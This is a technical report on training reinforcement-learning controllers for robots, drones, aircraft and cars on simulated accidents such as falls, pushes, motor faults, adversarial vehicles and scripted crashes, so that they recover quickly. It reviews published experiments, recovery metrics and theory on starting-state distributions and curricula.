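# Training Reinforcement Learning Controllers on Simulated Accidents to Speed Up Recovery

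## Why a controller needs to practise accidents

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Engineers use it for walking robots, vehicles, power grids and computer services. They usually train the controller in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would respond to each action, because mistakes there do no real damage.

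Training on staged accidents is a variant of this method. The designer or an algorithm deliberately causes a failure during training, such as a fall, a crash, a short circuit or an overloaded server, and the controller earns reward for returning to normal quickly. Designers do this because a controller trained only on normal operation gets almost no experience of what happens after a failure.

### A walking robot and the basic terms

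In *Humanoid*, a simulated task from the Gymnasium library, a human-shaped body has to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. The state is the full condition of the body and its surroundings at one instant. The controller observes it as 348 numbers, including joint angles, velocities and the forces on each body part. Every 0.015 seconds, the controller picks an action, which is a set of 17 torques, one for each powered joint axis. Training changes the policy, which is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. A real robot has less information than a simulated one, so *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), which trains a humanoid to get up after a fall, uses the full state during training but gives the finished policy only what onboard sensors can measure.

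After each step the simulator returns a reward, a single number. The humanoid earns 5 points for every step on which its torso is between 1 and 2 metres above the ground and further points for forward speed, and it loses some for large torques and hard contacts. Training aims at the return, which is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

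Discounting alone slightly favours faster policies. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a policy that receives a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. With a discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, set to 0.99, that reward is worth 0.86 if the policy takes 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending. After each episode, the simulator resets the robot to a starting state. The humanoid starts upright with its torso at a height of 1.4 metres, with tiny random changes to its starting position and velocity. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, or 15 seconds, but ends immediately if the torso leaves the permitted range of heights.

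A policy-gradient method improves the policy by estimating from recorded experience which actions led to more reward than expected, then adjusting the network to make those actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which alternates between collecting new experience and updating the policy. PPO clips the objective so that changing an action's probability by more than, say, 20 per cent in a single update brings no further gain.

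### What ordinary training leaves out

Because the episode ends when the torso drops, the policy can learn to avoid falls but not to recover from them. A humanoid that falls at step 400 forfeits 600 steps of standing reward, or 3,000 points, so training strongly favours staying upright. But the simulation stops at the fall, so nothing the robot might try on the floor earns a reward or penalty. Its behaviour there is whatever the network happens to output for inputs that never appeared in training.

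*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) notes that many walking tasks end an episode when the body sinks too low or hits something, which keeps the robot in valid poses. This rule also saves computing time, since a robot thrashing on the ground produces little data that helps it learn to walk. The paper had to drop the rule because its task requires the robot to fall and then get up.

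A competent walker seldom falls, so letting episodes continue after a fall would not give it enough practice at recovering. In an invented example, a policy falls in one episode out of 1,000, and training continues for another 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The robot falls 100 times in about 100 million steps. If every episode stops at the fall, the data contain no steps from a robot on the floor. If episodes continue, and falls come halfway through on average, the data contain 50,000 such steps, or one in every 2,000. Those steps come from only 100 falls, too few to cover the ways a robot can land, such as on its back, on its face or with an arm trapped under the torso. If the designer starts 15 per cent of the episodes with the robot already down, the policy gets 15,000 falls to practise on instead of 100.

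Early training provides some practice with accidents, because an untrained humanoid falls over in nearly every episode, but at that stage the policy can barely move its limbs purposefully. PPO also bases each update on fresh experience, so whatever the policy learned about the floor in its first hours can fade once it stops falling.

*Stubborn* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the ending rule, using a humanoid that learns to copy recorded human movements. In this kind of task, a training episode usually ends as soon as the robot strays too far from the recording. Yang and colleagues instead gave the episode a 0.5 per cent chance of ending on every step on which the robot's body is more than 25 centimetres off in height or more than 90 degrees off in orientation. A robot that stays down thus gets 200 steps on average, or four seconds, before the episode ends. They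 then applied 40 strong disturbances to each trained policy during one dance. By the stricter of their two standards, the policy trained with the random ending resumed the dance after 36 disturbances, and a version trained without it after 22. A third version, which allowed a fixed 200 steps before stopping, resumed after 39, so the benefit does not seem to come from the randomness. Forty disturbances in one dance make a small test, but the gap between 22 and the other two results is wide.

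### Pomerleau's road follower

This problem predates these methods. In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using camera and laser images. *ALVINN* (1989) reports that the network trained on 1,200 simulated road images and then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped next to train it on live images while a person drove, but he expected that it would need to be shown "how to recover (i.e. return to the road center)" after a mistake, as well as how to drive accurately.

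*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) addresses a difficulty in training a network to steer a van from camera images. A person who drives well keeps to the middle of the road, so the camera never records the view from anywhere else. Pomerleau's software therefore simulated mistakes by shifting and rotating each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or to point up to 6 degrees off course. For each altered image, it calculated the steering that would bring the van back to the driver's line. With these images, the network learned a road in about five minutes and drove it at up to 20 miles per hour. Pomerleau also warned that a long straight stretch late in training would make the network "forget" how to handle curves. A walking policy could likewise forget what it learned from its early falls.

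Pomerleau's network learned by imitation, which requires a correct answer for every picture. He could calculate those answers with geometry, because it is easy to work out how to steer a van that is a metre too far left. Nobody has a list of correct torques for a robot lying on its side with one leg bent under it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need such a list as long as the designer can score the result, so it suits recovery from serious failures. Schulman and colleagues already demonstrated a task of this kind, in which a simulated humanoid had to run towards a target while being pelted with cubes and get up off the ground.

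Thirty years after ALVINN, *ADAPS* (Li, Wolinski and Lin, 2019) quoted Pomerleau's remark and argued that the data for learning from accidents should come from simulation, because real crashes wreck vehicles and injure people, and an expert would still have to label the recordings. It also explained mathematically why copying good driving breaks down. Suppose the policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on each step while it is on the expert's course. If errors did not affect later steps, the total cost over T steps would grow in proportion to Tε. But an error can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy may keep making errors until the end, so the bound on the total cost grows in proportion to T²ε.

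One system runs a driving policy in a simulator until the simulated vehicle crashes. A second simulator replays the situation and searches for safe paths, which the first simulator turns into training images. The system then trains the policy on these images and runs it again.

### Avoidance, fault tolerance and recovery

Although ADAPS discusses recovery, it teaches a car to avoid accidents, and its training does not cover what to do after an impact. For each crash, the system finds the first moment when its planning algorithm detects the danger and the last moment when the car can still escape, then plans safe paths from the states in between.

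Recovery is different from avoiding an accident or tolerating a fault. If the walking robot stumbles and catches itself with a quick step, it has avoided an accident. If a knee motor burns out and the robot limps on, it tolerates a fault, because the policy has to work despite lasting damage. Recovery starts after a failure, when the robot is lying on the floor with its motors in working order. It then has to return to a defined normal state and hold that state for a set time.

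A robot that falls only once a month may still be unable to get up without help, so a controller's skill at avoiding accidents is little evidence of its skill at recovery. Policies trained on simulated accidents can also learn different abilities. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pushes a simulated robot at random and disables some of its motors, but its reward is based on the damage the body takes in the fall, above all to the head and torso. *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (2026) trains a single policy to soften the fall, handle the impact and stand up again. This report focuses on recovery and discusses avoidance and fault tolerance only where they affect it.

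### The training loop

In ordinary training, episodes almost always start in normal states. A designer who wants the controller to practise recovery can change the starting-state distribution, which is the probability of starting in each state, so that more episodes start in failed states. Alternatively, the robot can start upright and be knocked over. In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025), every episode starts with the robot lying down, its torso and joints turned by up to 90 degrees either way, so that it may be face up, face down or on its side. *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* (2026) assigns each simulated robot to recovery practice with a probability of 15 per cent and keeps the rest on the ordinary task.

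The policy then acts, and the episode must last long enough for it to recover. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* allows ten seconds and stops early only if the robot tips too far over or moves too violently. The recovery robots in *Robust and Generalized Humanoid Motion Tracking* get three seconds during which instability cannot end the episode.

The designer then needs a score that covers both the speed and the quality of the recovery. To encourage speed, the designer can subtract a delay penalty for every step spent outside the normal state. Quality includes staying up. *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, for example, counts an episode as a success only if the robot stands and remains upright for the rest of the time. Recovery time, measured from a stated starting point, depends on how the normal state is defined. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the version with the fixed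 allowance took 473 steps on average to recover if its body had to come within 15 centimetres of the recorded movement, and 323 steps if 25 centimetres was close enough. At 50 steps per second, that is about nine and a half seconds against six and a half, for the same policy and the same success rate. A report of recovery time should therefore include the definition of the normal state. It should also include the success rate, which is the share of all staged accidents from which the controller recovers within the time allowed, because an average over successes leaves out the failures.

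The learning algorithm updates the policy from these scores, the simulator sets up new accidents, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of steps. Even this much training does not guarantee success. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a separate recovery policy for Ant, a simulated walking robot, for three million steps and used the version saved after two million, which still recovered unreliably.

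The last stage is a test on accidents held out of training, and Li and colleagues show what can happen without one. After their system had analysed a single crash into an obstacle on a straight road, the updated policy avoided the obstacle there in all 50 runs, but it crashed in all 50 runs on a curved road with an obstacle, despite having nearly 98,000 images from the straight road in its training data. The policy succeeded on both roads only after the system had also analysed a crash on the curved road.

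Testing a controller on held-out accidents helps only if they resemble the failures it will really meet. *SafeExplorer* randomises its starting states to imitate the failures of a task policy (the policy that does the ordinary job) that is still learning. It first tested the recovery policy on the same kind of states, which the designers had sampled themselves. The robot was always face up in these states, but the learning task policy could also leave it face down.

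## How accidents are staged in a simulator

The simplest way to stage an accident is to start the episode just after it, with the machine already in trouble. Designers can also push the machine while it works, break one of its parts, train a second agent to attack it, or script a known type of crash. All of these methods risk training the controller on situations that the real machine could never be in.

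### Starting in a failed state

In *FRASA*, Gaspard, Duclusaud and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to get a fallen humanoid back on its feet. The robot, Sigmaban, is 70 centimetres tall and weighs 7.5 kilograms. At the start of each episode, their program sets the joints to random angles and tilts the trunk forward or backward by a random amount, all within the robot's physical limits, then releases the robot above the floor. The motors hold the joint angles while the robot drops, and learning begins once the simulated body has come to rest.

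In some episodes the program starts the robot close to its standing pose instead. The reason lies in the reward, whose main term is

exp(−w‖ψ − ψ*‖²)

Here ψ lists the robot's joint angles and trunk tilt, ψ* lists the same values for the standing pose, and w sets how sharply the reward falls as ψ moves away from ψ*. The term equals 1 when the robot stands correctly and shrinks towards 0 as it gets further from that pose. An untrained policy that always started on the floor would get little reward signal for standing. Starting a few episodes nearly upright provides that signal and speeds up training.

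The physics also changes from episode to episode. The floor's friction coefficient varies between 0.25 and 1.5, the trunk's mass by up to 20 per cent either way, and the battery's voltage between 13.8 and 16.8 volts. A policy trained on only one floor with one battery charge may fail on others. An episode ends early if the trunk turns upside down or pitches too violently.

Training took between 13 and 37 minutes on a desktop computer. Gaspard and colleagues then compared the policy, on the real robot, with a fixed sequence of poses that the champion team in its league had used at the 2023 RoboCup, a robot football competition. In 20 attempts from each position, the robot took an average of 2.1 seconds to get up from lying face down with the policy and 3.2 seconds with the fixed sequence. From lying on its back, it took 2.7 seconds with the policy and 5.1 with the fixed sequence. They timed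 each attempt from the first movement until the robot began to walk, which it could do only after its trunk and all the controlled joints had stayed within 5 degrees of the standing pose for half a second.

These starts never include the robot lying on its side or with one arm trapped, because the policy moves the left and right sides of the body identically to make learning easier. This is tolerable for Sigmaban, which naturally rolls onto its front or back after a fall. A robot that can come to rest on its side would need sideways starts as well.

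### Why the starting state must be reachable

Dropping the robot and letting it settle produces realistic fallen poses, because a body at rest is in a position that its weight, the floor and its motors can sustain. Writing random joint angles and a random position into the simulator would be simpler, but some of the resulting robots would have a foot or an elbow inside the floor. A physics engine pushes overlapping bodies apart, often with great force, so these robots would shoot upwards at the first step, and the policy could learn to rely on that push. Others would start in the air or balanced on one hand. Practice from such poses is wasted at best, and at worst it teaches movements that don't work on a real floor.

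A pose can pass this test and still be rare in real falls. A walking robot that trips lands with its legs partway through a stride, whereas Sigmaban lands in training with angles sampled at random. A wide spread of poses probably covers most real falls, but it also means that some of the training is on poses that hardly ever occur.

For an aircraft, the starting speeds and rotations have to be realistic too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) trains a policy to bring a simulated F-18 out of a flat spin, in which the stalled aircraft turns like a disc and drops fast. The simulation starts with the aircraft meeting the air at an angle of about 71 degrees and turning at about 84 degrees per second. The aircraft then spins for 30 seconds before the policy takes over.

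Sayyed and colleagues included the 30-second wait to show what the uncontrolled spin looks like, but it also serves the same purpose as letting a dropped robot settle. The aircraft's own dynamics pull it into the spin, so after 30 seconds its speeds and angles fit together as they would in a real one. The policy stopped the spin and stabilised the aircraft, losing about 4,000 feet from a starting altitude of 8,500. Sayyed and colleagues write that the policy also copes with unfamiliar starting states, but this spin is the only starting state they specify.

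Demir, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning*, instead started episodes from across the whole range of upsets that a jet trainer might get into. By the usual definition, an aircraft is in an upset if its nose points more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, or if it banks by more than 45 degrees. The designers, who work for the trainer's manufacturer, ended any episode in which the force on the pilot went beyond −2g, twice the pilot's weight in the direction that lifts a person out of the seat. To recover from a steep climb, the policy learned to fly upside down while bringing the nose back to the horizon before rolling upright, which largely spares the pilot this force.

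In one simulated case, with the aircraft climbing at 45 degrees and banked at 100 degrees, the policy levelled the wings in about 6 seconds and a conventional controller took about 8. In another, with a climb of 60 degrees and a bank of 30, the policy took about 8 seconds and the conventional controller about 12. The policy also returned the aircraft to level flight, after about 8 seconds in the first case and about 10 in the second. The conventional controller never fully did so in either case. Company experts judged the policy faster over the whole range, but Demir and colleagues give recovery times only for these two cases.

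If the real machine can survive crashes, a designer can take the starting states from real accidents. *REFLEX* (Hermeler, Girardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 47 recorded collisions of a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, whose soft frame survives hitting a wall. The researchers sampled its position, orientation and velocities every 10 milliseconds, from 30 to 300 milliseconds after each impact, which gave 1,306 states. Because these states come after the impact, the simulator never has to compute a collision. Seventy per cent of the training episodes start from these recorded states. The rest start from invented ones, with tilts of up to 120 degrees and rotations of up to 2,500 degrees per second, faster than the drone's gyroscope can measure.

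In new collisions at about 5 metres per second, the drone recovered in 19 of 22 attempts, compared with 1 of 14 with its standard autopilot. The starting states do not explain all of the improvement. After an impact, the standard autopilot rejects correct velocity measurements and steers by a wrong estimate, while the new system resets that estimate as the policy keeps the drone stable. Hermeler and colleagues did not test a policy trained only on invented states, so they did not measure the benefit of the recorded ones.

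### Pushing a machine while it works

The simulator pushes the machine by applying a brief force to its body or suddenly changing the body's velocity. The designer chooses the push's strength, direction, point of contact and timing. If the push is realistic, so is the fall that follows, because the machine starts in ordinary operation and the simulated physics determines how it falls. The policy also practises during the fall, when the machine can still put out an arm or bend its knees.

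The strength of a simulated push is hard to set. A weak push teaches the robot only to keep its balance, and a push stronger than any it will meet causes falls it doesn't need to practice. Gaspard and colleagues used pushes to test their robot but not to train it. They let a 0.9-kilogram weight on a pendulum hit the robot while it was standing. A 4-joule hit from the front left it unstable for 0.54 seconds. A 5.5-joule hit left it unstable for 2.41 seconds, about as long as it takes to get up from the floor.

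The gap between these pushes is small. A weight of mass m and energy E has a momentum of √(2mE), and in these tests the weight stopped on impact, so it transferred all of that momentum to the robot. Dividing by the robot's mass of 7.5 kilograms gives a change in speed of 0.36 metres per second for the weaker push and 0.42 for the stronger. The calculation leaves out the grip of the feet on the floor, but it suggests that the robot would rarely fall if a designer sampled pushes evenly between 0 and 0.4 metres per second.

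The test also gives some evidence that practice from fallen poses helps the robot recover from pushes. After the hardest push, of 7.3 joules, the policy made the robot stable again in 2.4 seconds when the push came from the front and 2.3 seconds when it came from behind. The fixed sequence took 5.7 and 4.5 seconds. With the weakest push from either direction, the two performed about equally because the robot hardly needed to recover.

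Pushes can also come during a recovery. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) start each episode with a drone lying on the ground at an arbitrary angle, possibly upside down. Its propellers can reverse, which lets it flip itself over and take off. During the episode the simulator applies random forces and twists to the drone, and the policy has to infer them from how the drone moves. The real drone later recovered in wind and with extra weight attached.

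### Breaking a motor or a sensor

The program weakens a motor by multiplying its speed or thrust by a number below 1. Kim, Lee and colleagues ran one motor of a simulated quadrotor at 80 to 90 per cent of the commanded speed in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (2025). Thrust grows with the square of the speed, so the motor lost up to 36 per cent of its thrust (1 − 0.8² = 0.36). The researchers did not include complete motor failures.

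Their policy adds a correction of at most 20 per cent to a conventional controller's commands. It succeeded in 95 per cent of the test flights, compared with 53 per cent for the conventional controller alone. A flight counted as a success if the drone stayed within about 17 centimetres of its target for one second. This standard is lenient and does not measure how long the drone took to reach the target.

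*MAVEN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) staged more severe faults in a harder task, flying a drone through a series of points as fast as possible. In training, one of the four rotors loses 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 per cent of its maximum thrust. A second network estimates from recent flight data how the drone is responding to commands, and the policy uses this estimate to adjust its flying.

Zhou and colleagues tested three policies on 100 random courses. One, trained only on a healthy drone, completed 69 per cent of them with a thrust loss of 30 per cent, 11 per cent with a loss of 45 per cent and none with a loss of 60 per cent. Another, trained on the range of faults but without the second network, completed more than 96 per cent with losses of up to 45 per cent, but only 31 per cent with a loss of 60 per cent, which was outside its training range. With the second network, the policy still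 completed over 70 per cent with a 60 per cent loss. A real drone with an undersized propeller, which reduced one rotor's thrust by about 70 per cent, also finished both of its test courses.

Each simulated drone has its fault from the start of the episode, and the experimenters fitted the undersized propeller before take-off. The policy is therefore never trained on the moment when a rotor weakens in mid-air and the drone begins to tip. These results show how well the drone tolerates a fault it already has. To train and test recovery, the designer would have to switch the fault on at a random point in the flight and measure how long the drone takes to steady itself.

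If a propeller fails completely, a drone may be unable to return to its old normal state. Habib, Maqsood and ud Din (2025), in *Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a quadrotor that has to stay up on three propellers. To save the drone and its load, they gave up control over its horizontal position and the direction it faces, and trained the controller only to hold the drone's height for as long as possible. A designer who stages permanent damage has to define a new normal state like this, or the policy will receive a delay penalty that no action can stop.

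A fault can also make an unrelated accident harder to survive. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) describes tests in which a drone was pushed while its four thrusters were at 80, 90, 85 and 110 per cent of their normal strength. The learned policy, which had never trained with this fault, still recovered from considerable pushes, though from a much smaller range than with healthy thrusters. A controller that plans its actions with a mathematical model of the drone failed in almost every test because its model did not include the fault.

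Accidents often cause sensors to fail, and a good simulation reproduces this connection. Zhao and colleagues' drone measures its movement over the ground by comparing successive camera images. When it tumbles quickly, the images no longer overlap and the reading becomes useless. The simulated sensor therefore returns zero when the images move faster than a set speed, and below that speed it drops out more often as they move faster. If the designer switched the sensor off at random moments instead, the policy would often get good readings during a tumble, when the real drone has none.

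### Training an opponent to cause the accident

The methods described so far produce only accidents the designer has thought of. A second learning agent, which earns reward for causing accidents, may find others. Gupta, Coleman and Siegel (2020), in *Towards Safer Self-Driving Through Great PAIN (Physically Adversarial Intelligent Networks)*, tried this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One car, the learner, must drive a 1.4-kilometre route. The other, the adversary, starts some distance ahead, facing the learner, and tries to hit it as hard as possible.

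Both cars see the road through a front camera and choose among the same nine combinations of steering and speeding up or slowing down. Each receives the sum of several rewards and penalties:

| | Learner | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Reward for speed along the lane, penalty for going too slowly | Reward for speed along the lane, towards the learner |
| Collisions | Penalty for any collision | Reward for hitting the learner, penalty for hitting anything else |
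| Destination | Reward for nearing the end of the route, bonus for arriving | Reward for nearing the learner and the learner's starting point |
| Leaving the route | Penalty that grows with the square of the distance | The same penalty, but only beyond a set distance |
| Steering | Penalty for sharp steering | The same penalty |
| Acceleration | Penalty above a limit for grip and comfort | None |

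Gupta and colleagues found that without the last few terms, which cover the route, the starting point and the steering, the adversary learned to drive in circles at top speed and block the road. This caused many collisions, but they were so similar that the learner would have learned little from them.

Gupta and colleagues first trained a baseline policy alone on an empty road, then gave both cars a copy of it and trained them against each other. They ran 100 trials in each setting. Among 50 other cars driving normally, the baseline covered 95 per cent of the route in 23 trials, while the learner did so in 49 trials after 243,000 episodes and in 61 after 353,000. With five parked cars in the way, the figures were 4, 12 and 22. All three policies always finished on an empty road, so the training had not made the learner too cautious to complete the route.

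These gains do not prove that an adversary is necessary. The learner had encountered another car in every episode of its extra training, while the baseline had encountered none before the tests. Training in ordinary traffic might have helped as much, but Gupta and colleagues did not train a policy that way for comparison. Both versions of the learner did worse than the baseline against the adversary itself, which hit the baseline in 22 trials, the earlier learner in 34 and the later one in 28. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the adversary having trained against the learner, which suggests that it had found weaknesses that the learner's training had not yet fixed.

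One of their measures, the mean time to failure, was 45 per cent higher in traffic for the later learner than for the baseline, but it covers only the time before a crash. Most driving studies have the same limitation. They measure how many collisions a car avoids or how much damage it suffers, but seldom how long it takes to return to safe driving afterwards. Their methods of staging accidents could be used for recovery training, but their results are not evidence that such training works.

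### Scripting known types of accident

Accident statistics are a more predictable source of crashes than an opponent. In *Enhanced Transfer Learning for Autonomous Driving with Systematic Accident Simulation*, Akhauri, Zheng and Lin (2020) began with a US government report on the situations that most often precede collisions between vehicles, such as running a red light or changing lanes into another car. They built an intersection and a two-lane highway and placed two cars in each, one driving properly and one dangerously.

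For each run, the program draws six quantities at random: the cars' mass and speed, the braking force, the density of fog, and the length and width of any lane change. Akhauri and colleagues took the distributions for mass and speed from published data, but had little data on the other four and set them by judgement. They left out slippery roads because their simulator handled them poorly, although the government report attributes 12 per cent of red-light crashes to straight, slippery roads in bad weather.

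Each run lasted ten seconds, and the cars touched in about 29 per cent of roughly 1,000 runs. Akhauri and colleagues kept the near misses too, since a careful driver also avoids passing too close. They used the recordings to train a steering network by imitation, as Pomerleau had done. On 166 real road images, its average steering error was 2.3 degrees, compared with 3.3 degrees for a network trained without the simulated data. Those images came from ordinary driving, and they had no labelled recordings of real crashes, so they could not test directly whether the network handles accidents better.

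*Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles* (Merola, Falchi and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning to three scripted emergencies in CARLA. The car ahead brakes suddenly, another car shoots across an intersection, or an oncoming car loses control and enters the learner's lane. Both cars start at a random speed between 30 and 60 kilometres per hour, at one of five places. The learner receives a penalty of 1 to 100 points for a collision, depending on the force of the impact, so a lighter collision is still better when it cannot avoid one. Smaller rewards and penalties encourage it to cover distance, keep to a sensible speed and follow the road.

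After about 6,000 episodes, which took five hours, the car avoided almost every collision and had only light ones in some of the hardest cases. Merola and colleagues tested it on the same three emergencies it had trained on, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle a different one. They also made the episodes only six seconds long, the shortest time a car that acts correctly needs to get through all three. A car that crashes after four seconds therefore has at most two seconds left to practise regaining control.

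## Choosing which accidents to stage and how often

For accidents that begin an episode, the designer uses the starting-state distribution to set which ones occur and how often. Its probabilities add up to 1, so more practice at one accident means less practice at the others or at normal operation.

### Why training has to cover the accidents

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved a limit on how far a trained policy can fall short of the best possible one:

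J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε / (1 − γ)² × maxₛ [d*(s) / μ(s)]

The left side is the shortfall. Here π* is the best policy, π is the trained one, and J is a policy's average reward per step in the situations that matter after training, with later steps given less weight. On the right, μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts in state s, d*(s) is the share of its time that the best policy spends in s, and γ is the discount factor. Finally, ε is an upper limit on how much better the best action in a state could be than what the trained policy usually does there, averaged over the states that come up in training.

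*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) calls the largest ratio d*(s)/μ(s) the distribution mismatch coefficient. The formula includes it because the average can be small even when the controller makes a serious mistake in a rare state. If the robot is on the floor in one training step out of 1,000, a mistake there adds only a thousandth of its size to the average, so ε can be tiny even if the robot can't get up.

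Take an invented example with two states, standing and fallen. People sometimes knock the robot over, so even the best policy spends 5 per cent of its time on the floor. The mismatch coefficient then depends on how many training episodes start there:

| Training episodes that start on the floor | Ratio for standing | Ratio for fallen | Mismatch coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | Infinite | Infinite |
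| 0.1 per cent | 0.95 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 per cent | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 99 per cent | 95 | 0.05 | 95 |

If no episode starts on the floor, the formula guarantees nothing. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that equal probabilities keep the coefficient at or below the number of states, which is 2 here, so an even split is safe even if the best policy is unknown. *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reaches a similar result for tasks of fixed length in which training can begin at any time step. Its bound on the mismatch is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest starting step, so halving that probability doubles the bound.

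*PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes a driving model whose training data contained only successful driving. In many test runs, the model kept accelerating after a collision and often hit something else. It learned by imitation, so the formula does not strictly apply to it, but its behavior shows what can happen with no coverage.

The formula is more useful as a guide than for predicting how a real policy will perform, because the bound is usually far too loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. The formula also covers only the states that the best policy visits in the situations the designer chooses to count. If those include only undisturbed walking, the best policy never falls and the formula doesn't require any falls in training, so the designer has to decide first to include accidents.

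Kakade and Langford also give a tighter form of the bound that replaces the probability of starting in a state with the share of training time the policy spends there. A robot that starts on the floor and gets up then practises standing, but a competent robot that starts upright rarely practises getting up. Too many starts on the floor therefore probably do less harm than too few, provided that the robot learns to get up and the episode continues afterwards.

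Training can also reduce a policy's practice in a state it visited at first. In a two-state example by Kakade and Langford, the policy starts out spending 80 per cent of its time in one state and 20 per cent in the other. As it improves in the first state, it stays there more, and the second state's share of its time drops as low as one in ten million. Improvement then stalls, because the policy needs experience of the second state to get better. Much the same happens to a humanoid that learns to walk before it has learned to get up.

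Experiments support the general advice but suggest smaller benefits than the theory does. In *Position* (2024), training from a wide range of starting states improved the policy across more of the state space than training from the ordinary starts, but none of the methods tested came close to the best possible values.

### Random poses, chosen poses and demonstrations

A robot that can fall into thousands of different poses cannot be trained equally on all of them. Zhang, Yu and Li (2021), in *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills*, describe three common substitutes: random poses, a few poses chosen by hand, and poses from demonstrations. They compared their own method with the first two on a simulated Bittle, a small four-legged robot with eight joints.

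They first dropped the robot from 35 centimetres with random joint angles and kept 2,400 poses in which it came to rest. Many drops ended in the same few positions, and other positions were rare. Random starts therefore waste episodes on poses the policy has already mastered and give it too little practice on rare ones. Poses chosen by hand avoid this repetition but can miss positions that nobody thought of.

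Their own method picks a small set of poses from which the robot can easily reach all the others. They define the accessibility of pose B from pose A as e⁻ᵗ, where t is the shortest time in seconds the robot needs to move from A to B. Accessibility is 0.37 for a one-second move and 0.05 for a three-second move. It depends on direction, since a standing robot can lie down much more easily than a lying robot can stand up. To estimate t, they put the simulated robot in pose A, commanded its joints to the angles of pose B and timed how long it took to settle there.

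An algorithm then sorted 1,000 of the poses into 43 clusters. As the centre of each cluster it chose the pose from which even the least accessible member was as easy to reach as possible. Every training episode started from one of these 43 centres. Zhang and colleagues tested the best policy from each method on 500 other fallen poses, with three seconds to stand up:

| Training starts | Training episodes | Recoveries out of 500 |
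|---|---|---|
| 43 cluster centres | 1,200 | 497 |
| Random settled poses | 1,600 | 473 |
| Nine poses chosen by hand | 1,600 | 458 |
| One lying pose | 1,600 | 463 |

Training on the cluster centres cut failures from 27 with random poses to 3, with a quarter fewer episodes. The paper's abstract reports a larger reduction, 40 per cent, based on how fast the learning curves levelled off. Clustering alone does not explain the gain, because two versions that grouped the poses by ordinary geometric distance led to 459 and 472 recoveries, no better than random poses.

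Training with 400 fewer episodes saves 80 minutes of simulated time, at 12 seconds per episode, but estimating a million accessibility values took up to 20 hours on a desktop computer. The method is worthwhile if the designer reuses the poses over many training runs, or if the higher success rate justifies the extra computing time. Zhang and colleagues did not test it on a real robot.

They did not test starts from demonstrations either, and objected only that demonstrations limit what the policy can learn. In *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Ahmad and Finn (2022) provide some evidence for such starts. On a simulated task of arranging objects on a table, they compared training from the standard starting states with training from states that the best policy passes through. The second method learned faster and performed nearly 18 per cent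 better, even though the test used the standard starts.

The best policy is rarely available, so Sharma and colleagues used a few demonstrations in its place. Between attempts at the task, a second policy moves the robot back to states like those in the demonstrations, some close to the goal and some far from it. Using this method to train recovery would require demonstrations of a machine recovering from an accident.

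### From easy accidents to hard ones

The best distribution of starts can change during training. An untrained policy needs accidents it can sometimes recover from by luck, while a skilled policy needs harder ones. A schedule that moves from easy to hard accidents is called a curriculum.

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, automated such a schedule by training backwards from the goal. Their tasks included placing a ring on a peg and turning a key in a lock, with a reward only for success. The first episodes start next to the finished state. The program takes short series of random actions to reach nearby states, trains the policy from those states and records how often the policy succeeds from each. It keeps the starts that lead to success sometimes but not always, explores outwards from them and repeats. It also mixes in starts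 from earlier rounds so that the policy's success rate from them does not fall.

The preference for intermediate difficulty follows from the variance of the reward. If the policy succeeds with probability p, a success-or-failure reward has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is one half, about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent and zero when the policy always fails or always succeeds. If every attempt ends the same way, the reward can't show which actions were better. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020), a survey, likewise explains the lower limit on success as a way to ensure there is something to learn from.

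Random actions generate the new starts, so the machine can reach every one of them. But Florensa and colleagues assume that the machine can also get back, and that random actions can take it in either direction. This assumption holds poorly for falls. Random actions can put a standing humanoid on the floor within about a second, but they will almost never stand it up again, so the curriculum could jump from very easy starts to very hard ones. The near-upright starts used to train Sigmaban, the small humanoid described earlier, help to provide the intermediate difficulty.

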